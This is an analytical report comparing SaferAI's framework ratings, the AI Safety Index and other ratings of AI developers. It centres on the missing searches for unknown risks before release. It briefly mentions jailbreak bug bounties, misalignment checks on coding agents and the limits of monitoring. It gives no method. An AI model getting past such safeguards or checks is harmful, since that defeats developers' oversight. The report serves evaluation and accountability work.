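The rows for OpenAI and Meta list no manipulation tests. The Institute mentions this omission in its findings for Meta but not for OpenAI, and two reviewers singled out OpenAI for the broadest coverage of risks. Reviewers may have given more weight to OpenAI's many other tests, or the comments on Meta and OpenAI may have come from different reviewers. In either case, reviewers don't deduct a set number of points for a missing domain.

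Elicitation means drawing out everything a model can do, for example by giving it tools or more time to reason, or by testing a version trained without refusals. Poor elicitation can hide a danger, and the Institute describes good elicitation as a sign of commitment to "risk discovery". But most of the evidence concerns named domains. In one biology test, for instance, Anthropic gave the model search tools and specialist software for long virology tasks, which helped the company better measure a danger it already knew about.

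Some testing in the sheets was open-ended, but it was still limited to particular domains. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Opus 4.7 for cyber risks in this way. Outside researchers also probed GPT-5.5, OpenAI's flagship, on biology and cybersecurity without a fixed script. They could have found a new route to harm within those two domains, which would count as an unlisted risk, but their brief did not cover dangers in other domains.

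To check for misalignment, OpenAI replayed situations from its staff's use of coding agents to see how GPT-5.5 would behave in them. Anthropic reviewed samples of its model's training and piloted a review of how the model behaved in use at the company. These methods may be a better source of unlisted risks than a fixed set of questions, because real work can trigger behaviour that no test designer thought of. However, a reviewer or monitoring system must still recognise odd behaviour as dangerous.

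### Outside testers and bug bounties

The survey produced some facts useful for grading criterion 1.2. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported that the longest continuous access they gave an outside tester before release was more than two weeks but no more than three. Both raised the usual usage limits for testers and gave them a version of the model with some safeguards removed.

Three weeks is half the time given in the invented framework passage, and these testers were mostly checking for named dangers. Three weeks might be enough for a team that already knew the model well, but the answers in the Index's sheets don't include a reason why.

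The timing of outside testing also matters, because an outside team can't protect a developer's own staff and systems from an unlisted danger if hundreds of employees already have the model. OpenAI completed its outside testing after some period of broad use inside the company, whereas Meta completed its testing before such use began.

The answers also suggest what might happen to an unexpected finding. OpenAI requires testers to get its approval before they publish pre-release results, and it has the final say on what appears in its system cards. Google DeepMind publishes its own summary of outside testers' findings and has the final say over the text. Both companies state that testers' payment never depends on their conclusions. These controls over publication would have made it difficult to get full marks for non-interference, which SaferAI once scored under criterion 1.2. The controls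 may also protect confidential information that could help an attacker, so the approval rule alone doesn't show that a company has suppressed anything.

A bug bounty pays outsiders who report problems. It could be a cheap way to look for unlisted risks, because it reaches people a company would never think of hiring. In practice, companies offer rewards mostly for problems they can describe in advance:

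- **OpenAI** offered $25,000 to the first person to find a universal jailbreak that would get GPT-5.5 past all five of its biological safety questions.
- **Anthropic** pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, in a private programme that covers biological questions.
- **Google** pays up to $20,000 for problems in its AI products, including "rogue actions".
- **Meta** limits its AI bounty to privacy and security problems.
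- **xAI** excludes model behaviour and AI safety from its programme.

None of these programmes explicitly pays for finding a new kind of danger. Google's is the most open, but even there, a researcher who noticed that a model was unusually good at befriending lonely people would struggle to present that as a bug.

Meta's entry also shows why it is useful to check the summary against the grading sheets. The Institute's summary lists bug bounties that "cover catastrophic risk factors" among Meta's progress highlights, but the grading sheet describes a programme restricted to privacy and security, with no update since Muse Spark came out. Reviewers received the sheet, so they had the narrower description.

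### What reviewers said about the list of dangers

In a comment on Risk Assessment, one reviewer came close to addressing unlisted risks. The reviewer thought that companies define dangerous capabilities too narrowly and don't discuss how they choose which risks to cover, and called the prevailing focus "out of touch with the reality of risks (including death)".

This complaint is mainly about known dangers, which SaferAI would cover under its criteria for known risks. A company could satisfy this reviewer by adding several well-documented harms and explaining its choices, without looking for anything new. In its findings on Risk Assessment and Safety Frameworks, the Institute quotes no reviewer who asks companies to search for dangers nobody has described. The Winter 2025 edition also criticised the narrow scope of companies' tests.

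The reference to death probably concerns harms that the Index covers elsewhere. One of the two new indicators, under Current Harms, records serious incidents and how companies responded to them. Families have sued AI companies, including OpenAI and Google, claiming that chatbots encouraged or affirmed self-harm by users who then died by suicide. The courts haven't necessarily accepted these claims, but reviewers considered them when grading.

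Self-harm isn't a risk domain in OpenAI's framework. The framework covers only severe harm, which for OpenAI means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. A company may handle self-harm under other policies, so its absence from the framework doesn't prove that nobody at the company was looking for it.

The incident indicator lets the Index count an unlisted risk in a way that SaferAI's rubric can't. A company can score well on all its planned tests and still lose marks because its product hurt people in a way that its framework didn't cover. But this evidence appears only after harm has occurred or someone has publicly alleged it. If a company finds a similar danger before release and quietly fixes it, the Institute may have nothing to record.

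### Grades in the two latest editions

The Future of Life Institute graded eight companies in Winter 2025, and Mistral joined them in Summer 2026.

| Developer | Risk Assessment, Winter 2025 | Risk Assessment, Summer 2026 | Safety Frameworks, Winter 2025 | Safety Frameworks, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | B | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C+ | C+ | C |
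| Meta | D | D+ | D+ | C- |
| xAI | D | D- | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | D+ | F | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D | F | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | Not graded | F |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also led the Summer 2025 edition. All three now have a C+ for Risk Assessment, but OpenAI has the highest score before rounding. The Future of Life Institute attributes OpenAI's higher score to the company's wider range of tests and its use of several outside testers.

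Risk Assessment grades fell for six of the eight companies that appear in both editions. Reviewers complained that no company had run a human uplift trial on its flagship model. Such a trial measures how much better people perform a dangerous task with the model than without it. Reviewers also noted that companies almost never have their safety tests independently reviewed. These serious gaps don't fully explain the drop, because the Winter 2025 edition had already noted that Anthropic's latest assessments lacked an uplift trial, and Anthropic still got a B.

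Changes to the panel may have contributed to the changes in grades. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman served in Winter 2025 but not in Summer 2026, when Trager joined. With only seven or eight reviewers, and fewer in some domains, one stricter newcomer could lower an average by a grade step. xAI's grade for Safety Frameworks fell from a D+ to a D between the two editions, although the latest version of its framework in the sheets dates from August 2025, before both.

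A developer's Safety Frameworks grade can also change for reasons that have little to do with its list of dangers. The Institute praised Google DeepMind for adding manipulation, misalignment and internal deployment to its framework, yet the company's grade fell from a C+ to a C. Reviewers objected that it had effectively dropped its earlier commitments to pause and hadn't made clear who could stop a release. Anthropic's grade rose to a B- after it, too, had weakened its commitment to pause. One reviewer thought the change had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but the panel still rated Anthropic's framework the best.

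Alibaba Cloud rose from an F to a D- without publishing a framework. Reviewers gave it and Z.ai some credit for having dedicated safety teams. The Institute also gave reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation so that they wouldn't judge Chinese companies only on the voluntary documents common in the United States. This seems a fair way to assess how a company manages risk, but it means a passing grade for Safety Frameworks doesn't guarantee that the company has a framework.

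The Institute publishes the Index twice a year. The previous winter edition came out in December, so a Winter 2026 edition would normally follow towards the end of the year.

### How Anthropic gets a B- without a search

Anthropic has the highest grade for Safety Frameworks, even though the Institute found no measures in Anthropic's documents for identifying new risk domains before release. Reviewers praised the company's definitions, thresholds, risk tiers and threat modelling. They also credited it with naming an executive responsible for the policy, commissioning outside reviews of whether it follows its own procedures, and requiring outside review of some of its risk reports.

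The search for unlisted risks could count for only a small part of the domain grade. Suppose a reviewer weights the domain's four indicators equally, so that risk identification counts for 25%, and uses SaferAI's weights within risk identification, where unknown risks count for 20%. The search would then be worth 0.25 × 0.20 = 5% of the domain grade. The Index doesn't require these weights, and the actual reviewers may have used very different ones.

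If Anthropic earns 2.85 grade points for everything else and nothing for unknown risks, the result is:

- **With no search:** (0.95 × 2.85) + (0.05 × 0) = 2.71, a B-
- **With an excellent search, worth an A:** (0.95 × 2.85) + (0.05 × 4.0) = 2.91, still a B-

Under these assumptions, Anthropic could hire the eight full-time searchers from the invented framework passage, pay for the outside team as well, and still get the same letter grade in this domain. If every reviewer's score rose by the same 0.2 points and the Institute averaged the exact scores, Anthropic's overall score would rise by about 0.03, from 2.66 to 2.69, which would still be a C+.

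The indicator's definition mentions open-ended red teaming, and the sheet records that Anthropic's documents contain no measures for finding new domains before release. A reviewer who considered the search essential could justify a C or lower on that basis alone. If four other reviewers gave a B-, a single C would lower the average from 2.7 to 2.56, and Anthropic's published grade for the domain would be a C+.

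## What the scores leave out and how far they can be trusted

SaferAI gave Anthropic and OpenAI 0% for unknown risks, although both companies go beyond a fixed list of tests when they explore their models before release. The scores are open to several other objections, and SaferAI has answered some better than others.

### What two developers did without promising it

The Future of Life Institute's grading sheets include the closest examples to an open-ended search for unlisted risks. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI checked for misalignment partly by studying how models behaved in real work, and outsiders explored Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 freely within one or two known domains. Either activity could have turned up an unlisted risk, but neither was a dedicated search open to every kind of danger.

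If SaferAI accepted system cards as evidence and gave Anthropic and OpenAI 25% each for both internal and third-party search, each company's total would rise by 0.05 × 25 = 1.25 points. Anthropic would still lead OpenAI overall, but on criterion 1.2 the two would move from a tie for last place to a tie for first, ahead of Amazon's 10%. The ranking on this criterion depends heavily on which documents SaferAI accepts as evidence.

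Stelling and colleagues accept that a company with strong internal practices can score lower than one with weaker practices but clearer documents. They reply that they chose practices companies ought to document publicly. A detailed promise may expose a company to legal liability, but they see that exposure as part of the accountability frameworks are meant to provide.

They also point out that ratings can err in the opposite direction, by giving companies credit for promises they don't keep. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card, despite a commitment in its framework to share evaluation results. Public ratings could make this worse by encouraging companies to write strong promises mainly for their reputation. Without independent audits, outsiders can't tell whether a company's practice is better or worse than its documents suggest.

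SaferAI's reply is convincing for a regulator, who needs a commitment to enforce, but less helpful to a hospital that wants to know whether anyone looked for unlisted risks in the model it is about to buy. A 0% on criterion 1.2 means that SaferAI found no promise to search, though the developer may still have searched.

The scores go out of date, even as a record of promises. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists six versions between September 2023 and April 2026, two of them later than the one SaferAI scored. Google DeepMind and Meta have also published new versions of their own policies, so at least three of the study's twelve sets of scores describe text no longer in force.

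### A described search may not work

A developer could hire the eight searchers in the invented framework passage, give them six weeks, and still pass the checks if they listed only risks that everybody already knew. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that this limit applies to the whole rubric. A company can define capability thresholds but set them too high to catch a dangerous model in time, or promise outside audits but choose auditors who lack expertise. The researchers say that judging quality would require internal documents and data on whether the measures work.

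That data is especially hard to get for an open-ended search. A company can test a biology filter by trying to get past it, but it can't count the dangers its searchers missed. There are at least two partial substitutes, though:

- **A planted danger.** The company trains a copy of its model to have an unusual ability, such as winning the trust of lonely people, and gives the copy to its searchers without telling them. It then records whether they notice.
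- **A comparison after release.** A year later, the company lists the harms that users and journalists discovered and checks how many were in the searchers' report.

Both measures have weaknesses. Someone has to think of a danger before planting it, and a year without surprises may be luck. Still, a grader would learn more from either result than from a list of the searchers' qualifications. A developer could also publish such results in its framework, so SaferAI could give credit for them without inspecting the company.

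SaferAI's argument that better scores mean safer models also rests on an assumption. Stelling and colleagues write that closing the gap between typical and leading frameworks could substantially improve safety, "assuming Framework quality correlates with risk reduction". They suggest that future researchers compare developers' documented commitments with what developers do. The assumption is reasonable for a practice such as encrypting model weights, because encryption has a long record in other fields. It is much weaker for open-ended searches of AI models, because there is little evidence about which searches succeed.

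### How often would two graders agree?

Stelling and colleagues say they revised the scores until disagreements "were minimal", but their account of the process gives no figure for how often graders agreed. Readers can't check how closely the Index's reviewers agreed either, because the Future of Life Institute keeps their individual grades confidential. It could publish the range of grades for each domain without naming anyone.

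The percentage of marks on which two graders agree would be misleading for criterion 1.2, because most of the marks are 0%. SaferAI gave each developer two marks on this criterion, and of those 24 marks, 20 were 0% and four were 10%. Suppose a second grader, working alone, also gave 20 marks of 0% and four of 10%, but only two of the 10% marks went to the same entries as SaferAI's. The two graders would agree on 20 of the 24 marks, or 83%, despite disagreeing about half of the entries SaferAI had credited.

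Statisticians often use a measure called Cohen's kappa to correct for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement two people would reach by chance if each gave out the same number of zeros and tens at random:

- **Chance that both give 10%:** 4/24 × 4/24 = about 3%
- **Chance that both give 0%:** 20/24 × 20/24 = about 69%
- **Agreement expected by chance:** about 72%
- **Kappa:** (83 − 72) ÷ (100 − 72) = about 0.4, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance

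By most conventions, 0.4 is fair to moderate agreement at best. The second grader is invented, so the result is not evidence of how well SaferAI's graders would agree. It does show why the study needs a proper statistic, calculated from scores that people gave independently.

SaferAI apparently scored OpenAI's framework twice without any change in the text, which is the closest thing to a repeat test. OpenAI's score for known risks rose by 33 points, which adds 0.25 × 0.40 × 33 = 3.3 points to its total, though changes to the rubric may explain part of the rise. A three-point swing is enough to reorder much of the table, since OpenAI is one point behind Anthropic in the study and Google DeepMind and Amazon are two points apart.

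The best reason to trust SaferAI's scores is that readers can check its published reasoning. A zero is easy to check, because anyone can search a short framework for a passage the graders missed, but it is harder to judge whether a vague passage deserves 25% or 50%. The zeros on criterion 1.2 are therefore probably among the more reliable marks in the study, although Meta's workshops and Anthropic's duty to make "a compelling case" about overlooked threats give some grounds for disputing them.

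### A criterion that almost everyone fails

The twelve developers form 66 pairs, and only 29 of those pairs have different scores on criterion 1.2. The largest difference, between Amazon and the nine developers that scored zero, amounts to half a point out of 100, so the criterion could at most have broken a near tie, such as the one between Amazon and Microsoft at 18%.

The resulting ranking is hard to take seriously. NVIDIA's *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (2025) states that the company has no frontier models under development, yet NVIDIA outscores Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind on searching such models for unknown risks before release.

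Stelling and colleagues noticed this pattern more broadly, with a developer outside the frontier five scoring best on 24 of the 65 criteria. They suggest that the leading companies could learn from the others, or that companies further from the frontier can publish ambitious promises more easily because they face less pressure to carry them out. NVIDIA's "may" is hardly ambitious, so its lead on this criterion is probably due more to lucky wording than to either explanation.

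The stated aim of SaferAI's study is to find gaps between current frameworks and what other high-risk industries would consider standard. A column of zeros is useful for that purpose, and SaferAI can fairly say that ranking companies wasn't the study's main purpose.

However, the zeros hide differences between developers. Meta's workshops and Anthropic's duty to justify its threat models score zero under criterion 1.2, the same as saying nothing would. SaferAI could show more of these differences by marking resources and expertise separately again, as it did in July 2025, or by adding a score between zero and 10%. Readers could then see more easily which developers were close to making a real commitment.

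### SaferAI's part in G42's framework

SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, one of the three developers that received any credit for unknown risks. Stelling and colleagues disclose this in two notes, saying that SaferAI "contributed to the process". They don't specify there which passages it worked on or whether the people who helped write the framework also graded it.

The scores on criterion 1.2 show little sign of favouritism. G42's 7% adds about a third of a point to its total, and without it G42 would still be third, well ahead of Meta. NVIDIA got the same mark for a phrase as vague as G42's.

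The conflict matters more for the peer ceiling. SaferAI gave G42 90% for having a management risk committee, and the next best score was Meta's 25%. G42 also has the top score for external audits, at 90%, ahead of Anthropic's 75%. Stelling and colleagues treat one company's high score as evidence that others could do the same. That argument is weaker if SaferAI helped draft the commitment it scored, because the high score may partly reflect SaferAI's knowledge of how to satisfy its own rubric. The ceiling for unknown risks is unaffected, since Amazon scores at least as high as G42 on both parts.

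METR's comparison of the same twelve frameworks is a rough check on G42's high position. METR looked for nine common elements and found all nine only in the frameworks of G42, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. So G42's framework does seem to be one of the more complete ones, but METR records only whether an element is present, which is a less demanding test than SaferAI's.

The disclosure lets readers discount G42's place. SaferAI could also have asked someone else to grade G42, or published the peer ceiling with and without G42. The Index doesn't grade G42, so readers can't use it to check SaferAI's grade.

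### Why raters disagree about Meta and Google DeepMind

AI Lab Watch is a project by Zach Stein-Perlman that evaluates how AI companies work to avert catastrophic risks. Like the Index, it covers much more than their frameworks. The three raters give noticeably different pictures of Meta:

| Rating | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| SaferAI, study of twelve frameworks | 20% | 21% |
| AI Lab Watch, as quoted in that study | 20% | 5% |
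| AI Safety Index, Winter 2025 | C | D |
| AI Safety Index, Summer 2026 | C | D+ |

The percentages come from different scales, so the two scores of 20% don't mean the same thing. The order of the companies is easier to compare.

Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to the evidence each rater uses, since the other two raters also give credit for things like safety research and model cards. SaferAI's past ratings fit this explanation. In 2024, when SaferAI still counted all public documents, it gave Meta about half of Google DeepMind's score, according to Semafor. Meta moved ahead once SaferAI looked only at frameworks. But Meta published its first framework between the two ratings, in February 2025, so some of the change reflects that framework as well as the new method.

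SaferAI's one-point difference also depends on how it weights the four dimensions. Meta leads on three of them, and Google DeepMind leads on risk treatment, 27% to 20%. SaferAI gives each dimension 25%. If it gave risk treatment 40% and the others 20% each, the result would be:

- **Meta:** (0.20 × 23) + (0.20 × 27) + (0.40 × 20) + (0.20 × 15) = 21.0%
- **Google DeepMind:** (0.20 × 22) + (0.20 × 21) + (0.40 × 27) + (0.20 × 11) = 21.6%

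The ranking changes once risk treatment counts for a little over a third of the total. Someone who thinks safeguards matter more than governance paperwork could easily choose such a weight.

The choice of evidence doesn't explain everything. In Winter 2025, the Index's reviewers gave Google DeepMind a C+ for Safety Frameworks and Meta a D+, even though this domain relies on SaferAI's indicators and evidence. They may have given more weight to Google DeepMind's safeguards, or let their wider view of each company influence the grade. By Summer 2026, after both companies had published new versions of their frameworks, the gap in this domain had narrowed to one grade step.

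The Index and AI Lab Watch both disagree with SaferAI's order, but they are not fully independent, because the Future of Life Institute uses AI Lab Watch's record of companies' safety research as evidence in the Index's Existential Safety domain. That overlap doesn't determine the Index's order, though, since Google DeepMind has the higher grade in all six domains of the Summer 2026 edition.

Five companies appear in both SaferAI's ratings and the Index, and the two raters put nine of the ten possible pairs in the same order. They disagree only on Meta and Google DeepMind, and that disagreement has no bearing on unlisted risks, since SaferAI gives both companies 0% on criterion 1.2. Neither rater's totals show which company is more likely to spot a new danger.

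### Would another rubric notice the missing search?

The number of criteria affects whether a rating can reveal such a specific gap. In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung proposed grading frameworks from A to F on seven broad criteria, supported by 21 indicators, but didn't grade any companies themselves. They wanted governments, researchers and civil society to be able to judge frameworks, and thought regulators might later have to do so by law.

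This rubric has no separate grade for whether a developer searches for unlisted risks. The search would fit most naturally under robustness, one of the seven criteria. One grader could mark a developer down because its framework protects only against the risks it lists, while another could concentrate on other aspects of robustness and never consider unlisted risks. A reader who saw a C for robustness therefore couldn't tell whether a missing search had lowered the grade.

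This supports SaferAI's main criticism of broad rubrics, that terms like "robustness" don't specify what a company must do to earn a good grade. SaferAI expects a framework that scores highly on its 65 criteria to do well on broader ones too. That is plausible for a framework that scores highly on all 65, but it is less certain that a framework that does well on broader criteria would do well on SaferAI's. A developer could get respectable grades from Alaga and colleagues' rubric without searching for unlisted risks, as Anthropic did from the Index.

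Besides audits and surveys, Alaga and colleagues propose Delphi studies, a better way to deal with disagreement. Experts grade independently, see a summary of the group's answers and then grade again. If SaferAI graded criterion 1.2 this way, it could publish both the first-round disagreements and the final scores.

METR's list of nine common elements would be even less likely to reveal the gap, because METR chose elements that several companies had already adopted, such as capability thresholds, security for model weights, conditions for halting development and a process for updating the policy. A practice that nearly every company omits can't appear on the list.

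Of these ratings, only SaferAI's rubric separately scores developers' search for risks not on their lists. Its method has real faults, but without the rubric it would be much harder to see that this search is missing.

### Is the standard attainable?

Stelling and colleagues call their criteria an "aspirational benchmark" and say that the criteria don't represent current or achievable industry practice. A developer could still get closer to the benchmark on most criteria by copying its highest-scoring rival, but there is almost nothing to copy on unknown risks. Other evidence is therefore needed to show that developers can meet the criteria on unknown risks.

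The wider research on risk management is a possible source. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reviews the literature on each stage of the process, including risk identification, and sorts the unsolved problems into three types. In the first, scientists haven't agreed on a method. In the second, AI companies' practices conflict with established risk management, or the established methods are hard to apply to AI. In the third, the right practice is clear but companies haven't implemented it.

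SaferAI's checks for an open-ended search seem to involve all three types in Ziosi and colleagues' scheme. This classification is this report's own, not one of their findings.

| Part of the standard | Type of problem | Can a developer do it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to a dedicated search before release | Implementation | Yes. OpenAI came close in 2023. |
| Describe the team, its time and its access | Implementation | Yes. The developer only has to disclose its own arrangements. |
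| Justify why those resources are enough | Lack of scientific consensus | Only in part. There is no accepted rule for when to stop. |
| Carry over methods from aviation or nuclear power | Strain on established methods | Only in part, because a general-purpose model has no fixed use. |

The last row needs some explanation. Under the standards that Ziosi and colleagues draw on, a risk manager first defines what a product is for, who will use it and under what conditions. For an insulin pump, the answers are short, and a team can work through how each part might fail. A general-purpose AI model can write malware, comfort a grieving person and plan a drone flight, so the team has no comparably limited set of uses to work from. Ziosi and colleagues note that most existing AI standards were written for narrower systems, and that researchers have done relatively little to adapt established techniques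 to frontier AI.

A developer could therefore probably score 50% for its internal search by writing a few honest paragraphs. Full marks might be out of reach, because the developer would have to justify its resources by a standard that doesn't exist yet. SaferAI's advice would be better if it separated the two, so that companies couldn't use the missing standard as an excuse for not writing those paragraphs.

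Stelling and colleagues suggest in their discussion that a process for finding new risks could be as simple as a literature review. Almost any company could do one, and this is a more lenient standard than the title of criterion 1.2, which specifies open-ended red teaming. But a literature review mainly finds dangers that other people have already described, which SaferAI rewards under its criteria for known risks. If SaferAI also gave much credit for literature reviews under criterion 1.2, scores would rise without anyone exploring a new model.

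Ziosi and colleagues' paper is not independent of the ratings. Three of its 29 authors work at SaferAI, and two of those co-wrote the study of twelve frameworks. Two other authors, Robert Trager and Jessica Newman, have served on the Index's panel. The paper includes a note that its authors don't necessarily endorse all of it. The field is small, and the people who set the standards often help assess companies against them.

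### Have the ratings changed anything?

Google DeepMind publicly objected that SaferAI's July 2025 ratings didn't take all of its safety work into account, according to Semafor. SaferAI did leave some of that work out, deliberately, but the objection doesn't answer SaferAI's complaint that Google DeepMind makes few firm commitments. The company could address both concerns by committing to some of that work in its framework.

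Five of the nine companies in the Summer 2026 Index answered the Future of Life Institute's survey, so they consider the rating worth some staff time, but that doesn't mean they change their policies because of it.

There are three changes that a rating could have prompted:

- **Google DeepMind** added manipulation to its framework in September 2025, two months after SaferAI gave it 25% for its coverage of known risks.
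- **Meta** lowered the trigger for extra threat-modelling exercises in April 2026, after SaferAI had criticised the old trigger as too high.
- **Google DeepMind**'s framework of April 2026 includes a commitment to keep assessing whether severe risks may arise in other domains, which is the closest any of the frontier five has come to addressing criterion 1.2 since OpenAI dropped its workstream.

The timing fits in each case, but it is weak evidence. Two months is a short time for a large company to plan and approve a new risk domain. Google DeepMind also replaced firm promises with "may" in the same September update, which a company trying to please SaferAI would have avoided. Meta gave no reason for its new trigger in its change log.

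Legal deadlines are a strong alternative explanation for improvements in companies' frameworks. The Future of Life Institute observes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as compliance dates in the United States and Europe approached. SaferAI's criteria resemble parts of the EU's Code of Practice, so a company that rewrote its framework for European regulators could improve its SaferAI score without reading the rating.

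Companies also influence each other. Anthropic says that its first policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones. When Anthropic rewrote that policy in February 2026, its main stated reason was its competitors. According to GovAI, Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk depends on what all frontier developers do, and that it would fall behind if it slowed down alone. A poor score for unknown risks is a small consideration compared with this competition.

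Stelling and colleagues cite research finding that companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or their relations with regulators. But the clearest trend in frontier AI so far is towards weaker commitments. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the Index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause development. They did so while two organisations were publicly grading them on their commitments. The ratings may have prevented even larger retreats, but there is no way to tell from the published frameworks.

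A company could settle the question for its own framework by naming the rating in its change log. For example, if Amazon added a dedicated search before release and cited SaferAI's recommendation as the reason, that would be much better evidence of influence than any of the coincidences above.
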